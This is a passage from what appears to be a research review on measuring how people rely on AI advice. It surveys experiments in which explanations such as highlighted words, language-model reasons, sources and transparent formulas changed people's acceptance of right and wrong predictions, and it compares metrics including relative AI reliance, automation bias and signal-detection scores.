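Finally, accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose the cases are scans and missing a tumour is five times as bad as a false alarm. If the 32 errors under Explanation A are all false alarms, and the 24 under Explanation B are 21 false alarms and three missed tumours, then Explanation B does more harm (21 + 3 × 5 = 36, against 32) despite its higher accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues extend the framework to F-scores, which can penalise accepting a wrong prediction more heavily than rejecting a right one. That weighting doesn't solve the problem, because a doctor can miss a tumour either by accepting a wrong "benign" or by rejecting a right "malignant".

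Who the errors affect can also matter. In the occupation experiment, people who saw no explanation mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but 22% of the men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points without improving accuracy. With the highlights, participants were more likely to reject the prediction "teacher" for a woman, whether or not it was right, and they mistook more of the men professors for teachers.

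## Do explanations make people more selective, or only more willing to agree?

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same predictions without it. Suppose that in the running example, people who see only the predictions switch to the model's answer on 8 of the 20 disagreements where the model is right and on 6 of the 15 where it is wrong, which is 40% of each. Explanation A raises both rates to 60%, so it makes people more willing to agree. Explanation B raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 33%, so it makes them more selective. Accuracy is 67% with the predictions alone, 68% with Explanation A and 76% with Explanation B.

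Most explanations that researchers have tested work more like Explanation A. A few have helped people tell right advice from wrong, usually by giving them something they could check.

### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Lai and Tan assigned 80 people to each version of their task, and each person judged 20 hotel reviews. People who saw only the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time. Shading the ten words with the most weight in the model raised this to 72.5%.

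The gain came almost entirely from greater agreement with a model that was right on 87% of reviews. People who saw the shading agreed with the model 78.7% of the time. The group without shading agreed with it at most about 66% of the time, given that group's accuracy and the fact that it accepted right predictions at least as often as wrong ones. Given their own accuracy, the people who saw the shading must have accepted about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. If they had accepted 78.7% of the predictions at random, they would still have been right about 71% of the time.

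Another group saw the same number of words shaded at random. This also raised agreement, to 73.4%, although the shading contained no information about the review or the model. Agreement was still significantly lower than with the real shading, and Lai and Tan infer that people got something useful from the model's weights. But the real shading may just have looked more convincing. If it had helped people spot errors, we would expect a clearer difference between their acceptance of right and wrong predictions. That difference was statistically significant with random shading (p = 0.015) but not with real shading.

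Participants also agreed with the model more often when the researchers told them it was about 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy, even though this figure gave them no reason to follow the model. When the statement added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about ten percentage points, to roughly the same level as with no statement.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, found a more encouraging result with reviews from the same source. Their 200 participants each judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with a model's advice. Half of the participants also saw words highlighted in colours that showed which answer each word supported and how strongly. The model was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the team chose the 16 so that it was right on half.

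| | Prediction only | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answer, right advice: switched | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Right first answer, wrong advice: switched | 28.1% | 30.6% |

The first increase is borderline significant (p = 0.05) and the second is not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting helped people accept right advice without making them accept more wrong advice. The switching rates alone are weak support for this, because a significant increase and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. Judging by the published test results, the two increases differ by only about one standard error.

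The change in accuracy is better evidence. People's first answers were right about 55% of the time and the advice was right 50% of the time, so switching indiscriminately would have made them less accurate. Without highlighting, accuracy fell by 1.6 points after the advice, as expected from indiscriminate switching. With highlighting, it rose by 2.5 points, and the difference between these changes is significant (p = 0.02). The highlighting therefore seems to have made people slightly more selective, though the two groups' final accuracies, 54% and 56%, did not differ significantly.

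Schemmer and colleagues also say that the group without highlighting recognised wrong advice, because its members kept 72% of their right first answers when the advice was wrong. But they also kept 70% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, so they were reluctant to switch whatever the advice.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used models about as accurate as the participants, to limit the gains people could make merely by agreeing more often with a more accurate model. About 100 people in each group worked on one of three tasks. In two of the tasks, they judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beer in one task and books in the other, was positive or negative, with a model that was right on 84% of them. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in the LSAT, the American law school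 admission test, with a model that was right on 65%.

All the groups with assistance saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and arguments of up to two sentences for the logic questions. The reasons for correct answers came from a test preparation book. One of the researchers wrote arguments in the same style for the incorrect answers, and participants saw these when the model was wrong.

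No type of explanation changed overall accuracy significantly. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the prediction and its confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted words that supported the prediction. But explaining the recommended answer generally made people more accurate when the model was right, and on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the model was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

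Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% on the cases the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could judge those cases correctly on their own. Participants learned the right answer after every review, so they saw the model make obvious mistakes and may have become warier of it. The researchers caution that other differences between the tasks could also explain the result. Their suggestion also fits poorly with their observation that the model's errors overlapped more with people's on book reviews than on the other two tasks.

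The researchers also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the model less in those cases, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Low confidence alone was a poor reason to reject a prediction, because the model was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set. People needed to identify the seven wrong predictions, and they could not do that from a general sense of doubt.

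When one of the researchers, rather than software, chose the phrases to highlight, more participants called the explanations useful (for beer reviews, 53% versus 38%), but their decisions did not improve significantly.

Examples can also mislead. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested explanations that highlighted features, showed similar examples or did both, in an experiment with 274 people. None improved reliance compared with advice alone. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

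This contrasts with the small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, in which people made better decisions with examples than with highlighted features. Participants in that study had to think aloud, and Casolin and colleagues question whether people would study examples closely enough if they didn't have to. Casolin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on identifying birds, in which example images that conflicted with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. Participants may have judged the AI by whether its examples were accurate rather than using them to check the suggestion.

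### Transparent models and large errors

Some models are simple enough to show people in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a formula. The formula added or subtracted fixed amounts for features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. Because the answers were numbers, the researchers measured how far people's estimates were from the prediction.

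In the first experiment, when the apartments were ordinary, people who saw a short formula were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw only the output of a longer formula, but they did not follow the model's predictions more closely.

The researchers then tested whether people would notice a large error. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting this error, even though it did not make them follow the model more closely in general. An agreement score averaged over all the cases could easily have hidden this effect.

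The third experiment gave a different result. Participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula did not significantly change how much they corrected the inflated price. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted earlier participants from the apartment's odd layout, and that making their own estimates first had drawn these participants' attention to it.

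They tested this explanation in a fourth experiment by warning half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the formula again corrected the price less than those who didn't. Participants who were warned corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that the formula distracts people, though the warning also gave people a reason to suspect that the prediction might be unreliable.

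### Explanations from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons support the answer but may not describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect people who do not know the answer. Their 308 participants answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right on half of them.

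The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. They got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. They had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers were often more plausible than the right ones. The last two columns of the table are averages of the published figures for right and wrong answers.

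| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

Participants agreed with Theta most often when they saw explanations without sources. They were most accurate when they saw sources without explanations, which was also when they agreed least often. Because Theta was right half the time, accuracy could improve only if participants accepted its right answers more often relative to its wrong ones.

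Explanations did little to make people more selective. Without sources, explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 5, which looks like some improvement. With sources, they increased acceptance of right answers by 7 points and of wrong answers by 9. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. Sources did make people more selective. Without an explanation, sources increased acceptance of right answers by 6 points and reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10, and the difference between these effects is significant (p = 0.002).

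Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). The difference is encouraging, but only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed in other ways. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers.

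*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives a clear recent example of accuracy rising without better discernment. In this experiment, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. They had advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the cars each person saw. The AI based its overall advice on both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw its separate assessments of each, some saw written explanations, and some saw both the assessments and the explanations.

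The researchers report that "appropriate reliance", their term for accuracy, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The acceptance and agreement rates below follow from their published figures.

| Shown with the overall advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 56% | 65% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 70% | 63.1% |
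| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 69% | 63.9% |
| Both | 77% | 65% | 74% | 66.9% |

From the first row to the last, acceptance of right advice rose by about ten points and acceptance of wrong advice by about eight. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, the same overall rise in agreement, spread equally across right and wrong advice, would have raised accuracy by 4.6 points. The actual rise was 5.1. Participants would have done better still by accepting all the advice, which would have made them right on 75% of the cars.

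When the two separate assessments agreed, showing them to participants raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. The researchers had selected the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants therefore had no good reason to treat agreement as a sign that the advice was right. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions.

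### Why people follow explained advice

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. If so, an explanation should raise agreement with right and wrong advice by similar amounts, whatever it says. Shading words at random had roughly this effect, and so did showing people assessments of a car that agreed with each other. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. One said that a bare answer was "too hard to trust".

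Explanations can also make people more confident in their decisions without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles, seeing first the AI's answer and then an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Accuracy was similar after the explanation (48.8%), but the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

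This account is incomplete, because the content of an explanation has some effect. Real shading persuaded people more often than random shading, and contradictions seem to have discouraged some people from accepting wrong answers. People may also become readier to switch without trusting the AI more. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people with and without highlighting gave the AI almost identical trust ratings (4.40 and 4.45 out of seven).

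Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. They can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it, which takes no effort but risks an error. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, it gives people no new reason to check. But if the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check, people should accept fewer wrong answers.

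They tested this with a simulated AI that helped people find the exit of a maze. Mazes suit the purpose because a person can follow a proposed route and look for walls in its way, which is much easier than finding a route through a large maze. Across five studies with 731 people, the results matched the predictions:

- On easy mazes, explanations did not change overreliance. On harder ones, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only predictions.
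- Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.
- People put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

Paying people a bonus gives them a reason to examine an explanation but does not make the explanation look any better, so the effect of payment is hard to explain if people respond only to the appearance of competence.

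But a fall in overreliance does not by itself show that people have become more discerning, since people who reject more advice, right or wrong, will also accept less wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves describe an earlier experiment in which measures to make people think harder, such as delaying the AI's explanation, reduced acceptance of both right and wrong predictions. Casolin and colleagues criticise the maze studies for examining only overreliance. The maze task does give some reason to expect better discernment, because people who check a route should accept it if it leads to the exit.

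Effort also matters when checking an answer means opening a link. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, yet they accepted most of the wrong answers. The difference in accuracy may overstate the benefit of reading sources, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

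Checking an explanation usually takes knowledge as well as effort. Anyone can see that a route runs into a wall, but someone who cannot recognise a fake review may not know whether a highlighted word reliably indicates a fake. This would fit the suggestion that explanations helped with the model's errors on book reviews because most people could already judge those cases, though the evidence for it is mixed.

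These accounts are compatible. People who lack the knowledge to check an explanation, or who think checking isn't worth the effort, can still judge how relevant or fluent it looks. The experiments with transparent formulas suggest that an explanation can also draw attention away from the case itself. More detail can then make an error harder to notice, even for people who know enough to recognise it.

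### When explanations have improved discernment

Reviews of earlier research find no consistent benefit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. It also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

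An average effect of zero on accuracy can result from gains and losses that cancel out, as with the beer reviews. It can also come from averaging experiments in which explanations helped with others in which they did harm. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies that tested explanations of which features mattered in an individual case. They classify the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in two, negative in two and absent in one.

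The strongest recent evidence of improved discernment comes from another part of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty people answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was right on six of them. A quarter saw only the AI's answers. The others also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5, one written by an expert, or the probability the AI gave to each option. In the table, "recovery" means rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and choosing the right one.

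| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than people who saw only the AI's answers. Greater willingness to agree cannot explain this, and their accuracy of 72.5% was well above the 60% they would have scored by accepting everything. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper prints exactly the same test result for corrections as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Still, the difference in corrections is sizeable. People with explanations corrected the AI in 38 of the 80 decisions where it was wrong, compared with 22 of 80 for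 people without them.

The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 20 people per group, those who saw explanations from a language model accepted 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. That was the lowest recovery rate of any group with AI support, though the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.055). One plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can check an argument about a short text against the text itself, but it is harder to check a verbal account of a visual pattern against a picture.

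People could test each of the more successful explanations against something other than the model's own argument for its answer. They could look for walls in a maze, compare a claim with the figures that followed it, or open a source. The similar examples in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues came with correct answers, which showed where the model had gone wrong before. When people had no practical way to test an explanation, as with the highlighted hotel reviews in Lai and Tan's experiment, it mostly made them more willing to agree with the model.

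This pattern is a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, but no experiment has compared all these kinds of explanation on the same task, and some results do not fit it neatly. The highlighting used by Schemmer and colleagues helped a little with reviews that people could barely judge alone. The expert explanations in the LSAT study came from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They did not significantly improve accuracy in either study, although readers could have checked them against the question, much as they could with ChatGPT-5's. Being able to check an explanation is therefore not enough by itself, and even the people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

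## Which measures separate accepting good advice from accepting bad advice?

To separate accepting good advice from accepting bad advice, researchers need to know whether the advice and the person's final answer were right. Some measures also use the person's unaided answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

The table shows how three approaches label them. The usual scoring uses only the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The technology-dominance view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) and concerns how an AI system can influence people's judgement. The last two columns give the number of cases in the running example.

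| Unaided answer | Advice | Final answer | Usual scoring | Appropriateness view | Technology-dominance view | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 8 | 4 |
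| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 12 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 9 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 | 10 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
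| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 50 | 50 |

Over-reliance is always a mistake in the usual scoring, but it can be beneficial in the dominance view, where people "over-rely" whenever they give up their own answer for the AI's.

The appropriateness view does not label the four rows in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when someone keeps an answer after the AI supports it, nobody can tell whether that person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also doubt that reliance is involved when someone abandons an answer that the AI shared.

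People sometimes abandon an answer that the AI supports. In the knee MRI study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists changed about 6% of their decisions, but only about half of those changes were to the AI's answer. Since there were two possible diagnoses, the other half must have been changes away from the AI's answer.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong predictions that people accept, and underreliance as the share of right predictions they reject. They can calculate both without collecting unaided answers, so the scores suit concurrent designs. This table gives the underlying match rates for the running example, including the comparison group that saw predictions without an explanation.

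| | Unaided | Prediction only | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions matched | 71% | 83% | 89% | 94% |
| Wrong predictions matched | 50% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 21 | 13 | 9 | 28 |

The 9-point difference under Explanation A could pass for discernment, but it is only what remains of the difference in people's unaided answers. Switching in 60% of disagreements, whether the model was right or wrong, shrank it:

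$$\text{final difference} = (1 - \text{switch fraction}) \times \text{unaided difference} = 0.4 \times 21.4 = 8.6$$

The formula holds when people switch to right and wrong advice equally often and never change an answer that already matches the advice. If they copied every prediction, the difference would disappear.

The overreliance score of 80% is also easy to misread. People who saw Explanation A accepted 24 wrong predictions, but in 15 of those cases they had already made the same mistake on their own. In the other nine, they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues consider the difference between misleading someone and failing to correct them ethically important.

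A baseline measured without AI helps make this distinction. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from computer-generated X-rays, first without an AI and then with its recommendations. Both rounds used the same images in a different order, and pilot participants hadn't noticed the repetition. Johnson calculated overreliance for both rounds, but in the first round it can only mean that people made the same errors as the AI, because they had not yet seen its recommendations.

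### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use the unaided answers to remove these shared errors. They define two measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that people changed to follow right advice}}{\text{all wrong unaided answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers that people kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right unaided answers that met wrong advice}}$$

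| | Prediction only | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 12/20 = 60% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 9/15 = 60% | 6/15 = 40% | 10/15 = 67% |

Neither measure means much alone, because people can raise relative AI reliance just by switching to the AI's advice more often, and relative self-reliance just by switching less. A study that reported only relative AI reliance would make Explanation A look successful, because that score rises from 40% to 60%.

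With two options, people who don't keep a right answer have switched to wrong advice, so the rate of switching to wrong advice is one minus relative self-reliance. If people switch to right advice at the same rate, that rate and relative self-reliance add up to 100%. Explanation A and the prediction alone both give exactly 100%. Explanation B gives 147%, which means people switched to right advice at a higher rate than to wrong advice. In Johnson's experiment, the medians of the two measures were 61% and 42% for people told that the disease was mild, and 67% and 33% for people told that it was life-threatening. Adding medians is less exact than adding averages, but the sums of 103% and 100% suggest that both groups switched at nearly the same rate whether the advice was right or wrong.

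The measures also show how switching affects accuracy. In the running example, people and the model were both right from the start on 50 of the 100 cases, so

$$\text{final accuracy} = 0.50 + 0.20 \times \text{relative AI reliance} + 0.15 \times \text{relative self-reliance}$$

This gives an accuracy of 68% with Explanation A and 76% with Explanation B. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when it leads to complementarity. By their definition, reliance is appropriate with Explanation B but not with Explanation A, which leaves people less accurate than the model alone (70%).

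They also give a shorter test: people must correctly reject wrong advice more often than they mistakenly reject right advice. Passing it shows only that people are right more often than the model. Suppose people receive wrong advice 30 times when their own answer is right and right advice 10 times when their own answer is wrong, and they switch to the advice half the time in each situation. They reject wrong advice 15 times and right advice 5 times, so they pass the test and get 10 more cases right than the model. But by switching they lose 15 right answers and gain only 5, so they would have done better alone.

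With more than two options, the measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI give different wrong answers. If a doctor diagnoses tumour type B, the AI predicts type C and the tumour is actually type A, the case counts towards neither measure, whether or not the doctor switches.

Relative AI reliance also depends on how results are combined across people. Pooling everyone's cases gives more weight to people who made more initial errors. In an example from Casolin and colleagues, one participant errs once and ignores the right advice, while another errs twice and accepts it both times. Relative AI reliance is 67% if their cases are pooled, but 50% if their individual scores are averaged.

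Casolin and colleagues prefer to average individual scores, and they enter 50% as a neutral value for anyone whose first answers all match the AI's, since that person has no disagreements to score. But relative self-reliance averaged between 73% and 89% in their four groups, so each 50% would lower a group's average. Individual scores can also rest on very few decisions, since each participant saw only five wrong recommendations.

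In Johnson's study, people who thought the disease was life-threatening had significantly higher overreliance, but their lower relative self-reliance narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The reported effect size was the same for both measures. Small denominators may explain the different results, because overreliance was calculated from all 12 images with wrong advice, while relative self-reliance was calculated only from those that a participant had first diagnosed correctly.

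### Accuracy after initial disagreement

Some researchers combine the two kinds of disagreement into one score:

$$\text{accuracy after initial disagreement} = \frac{\text{right final answers in cases of initial disagreement}}{\text{all cases of initial disagreement}}$$

For two-option tasks, this measure is an average of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, weighted by how often each kind of disagreement occurs. It equals (12 + 6)/35, or 51%, for Explanation A and (16 + 10)/35, or 74%, for Explanation B.

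Two simple strategies provide baselines for these figures. In the running example, people who never switched would be right in 43% of disagreements, and people who always switched would be right in 57%. Explanation A therefore leads to worse decisions than accepting all the advice.

The score also depends on how often the model is right when it and the person disagree. If the model were right in 30 of the 35 disagreements instead of 20, people who still switched 60% of the time would score 57% instead of 51%, even though they judged the advice no better.

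In Berger and colleagues' 10 datasets, which give a realistic mix of right and wrong advice, people's unaided answers differed from the AI's in 34% of cases. The AI was right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13% when this happened. People then adopted the right advice 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time, which shows some discernment. But they switched so rarely that their accuracy after initial disagreement was about 52%, whereas always accepting the advice would have given about 62%.

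### Technology dominance

Cabitza and colleagues divide dominance into a negative part, automation bias, and a positive part, algorithm appreciation. They measure each by comparing the odds of two outcomes from the eight-case table. For automation bias, let *x* be the number of times people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, *y* the number of times they kept it, and *N* the total number of cases:

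$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{x/(N-x)}{y/(N-y)}$$

This ratio is (9/91)/(6/94) = 1.55 for Explanation A and (5/95)/(10/90) = 0.47 for Explanation B. A value above one means that people accepted wrong advice more often than they rejected it.

A second ratio, which Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias, again covers cases where people's own initial answer was wrong. It divides how often they rejected right advice by how often they accepted it. The ratio is 0.64 for Explanation A and 0.22 for Explanation B. Both of Explanation A's ratios reflect the same habit of switching 60% of the time, so they are not separate findings, one bad and one good.

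Casolin and colleagues observe that these ratios capture the same effects as the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. An automation bias of one corresponds to relative self-reliance of 50%, and a self-anchoring bias of one corresponds to relative AI reliance of 50%. (Campagner and colleagues mistakenly say that automation bias is one when relative self-reliance is zero, but it is then infinite.) Casolin and colleagues chose the percentages because they are simpler to calculate and interpret.

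Campagner and colleagues prefer the ratios. They object that relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance use only some of the cases, which makes the estimates less certain, while the ratios use all *N*. But the extra cases add almost no information. If the running example had another 900 cases on which people and the model agreed throughout, the automation bias for Explanation A would change from 1.55 to 1.50, and it would still depend on how people behaved in the same 15 disagreements.

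The word "bias" can also mislead. In the MRI study, self-anchoring bias was 6.94, by far the highest of the four clinical studies. The published figures imply that radiologists adopted the AI's answer in roughly 14% of disagreements when it was right and only about 2% when it was wrong. They were very reluctant to switch, but the AI was usually right when they did.

Campagner and colleagues also propose a score that uses changes in confidence to include cases where the person and the AI initially agree. Reliance counts as appropriate if the person becomes more confident when both are right, or less confident when both are wrong. Including these cases is reasonable, because advice can affect people without changing their answers.

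However, confidence can largely determine the score. Under Explanation A, people handled 18 of the 35 disagreements well, and the other 65 cases depend on confidence alone, so the score could be anywhere from 18% to 83%. Someone who felt surer whenever the AI agreed would score 68% without judging the advice. Rating scales also have a maximum, so a radiologist who starts at six out of six cannot become more confident and gets no credit for being right along with the AI.

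### Signal detection

The measures so far mix people's ability to recognise good advice with their general willingness to accept advice, or need two numbers to separate them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers another way to separate them. Here right advice is the signal. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong advice that they accept:

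$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A higher *d′* means people are better at telling right advice from wrong advice, and a *d′* of zero means they can't tell them apart. The value of *c* is positive when people tend to reject advice and negative when they tend to accept it.

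Researchers can calculate *H* and *F* from all final answers or, as Berger and colleagues do, only from cases of initial disagreement.

| | Unaided | Prediction only | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d′*, all final answers | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 1.15 |
| *d′*, initial disagreements | – | 0 | 0 | 1.27 |
| *c*, initial disagreements | – | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.21 |

The first row can be calculated without unaided answers from the people who saw advice, but it mixes their judgement of the advice with what they already knew about the task. People who saw no advice still score 0.57. The figure falls to 0.36 under Explanation A, although accuracy rises from 65% to 68%. The second row can only be calculated with unaided answers for every case, and it shows directly that people did not distinguish good advice from bad when they switched under Explanation A. The third row shows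 that Explanation A did change how willing they were to switch.

For the 34% and 20% acceptance rates that Berger and colleagues found, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63, which indicates weak discrimination and considerable reluctance to accept advice. These two problems can require different remedies. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. On book reviews, people were about as accurate as the AI and showed little general reluctance, so they needed to get better at telling when it was right.

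*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, treats an error in the AI's output as the signal, so a hit means correcting a mistake. Compared with treating correct output as the signal, this leaves *d′* unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, which can confuse readers.

The same paper deals with the problem that *d′* is infinite when someone accepts all the right advice, because *H* is then 1. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of opportunities, and to do the same for false alarms. Someone who accepts all of seven right predictions then has a hit rate of 7.5/8, or 0.94, while someone who accepts all of 70 has a hit rate of 70.5/71, or 0.99. With equal false-alarm rates, the second person's *d′* would be nearly a point higher just because they saw more cases. This makes *d′* unreliable for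 individuals in short experiments.

The calculation also assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong advice follow normal distributions with equal variance, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test this assumption. *c* measures how willing people are to accept advice, but how willing they should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### One standard or several?

Raees and Papangelis argue for standard measures so that researchers can compare results across studies. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 10 took the usual view of reliance, 10 the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, so at least five measured overreliance alone. In those experiments, an intervention that made people reject all advice would have looked like a complete success. A standard that required both measures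 would prevent this.

It would also help if researchers agreed on what "appropriate reliance" means. Schemmer and colleagues use it for complementarity, Campagner and colleagues use it for a score based partly on confidence, and other researchers use it for plain accuracy.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are the obvious candidates for a standard, but they require people's unaided answers. Asking people to answer before they see the advice can change how they respond to it. Schemmer and colleagues describe behaviour measured this way as an approximation of real behaviour, and suggest predicting unaided answers from earlier data where asking first is unsuitable. No one has shown that the same score means the same thing in easy and difficult tasks, or for experts and novices. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that evidence for the validity of these measures across domains is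 limited.

Language models make it even harder to set a single standard, because every measure in this section assumes that advice is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's answer can be partly correct, and that advice about a relationship or a career may have no correct answer to compare it with. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* partly solves this by dividing an answer into statements and counting how many false ones people correct and how many true ones they wrongly change. This method works for a factual report but not for advice on whether to leave a job.

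For tasks with two options and a known answer, researchers could standardise the data they report instead of the score. The eight counts in the first table are enough to calculate every measure here except those that use confidence, so readers could choose the measure that suits their question. Publishing the counts for each participant would also let readers decide how to average across participants.

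## Is it always a mistake to follow advice that turns out wrong?

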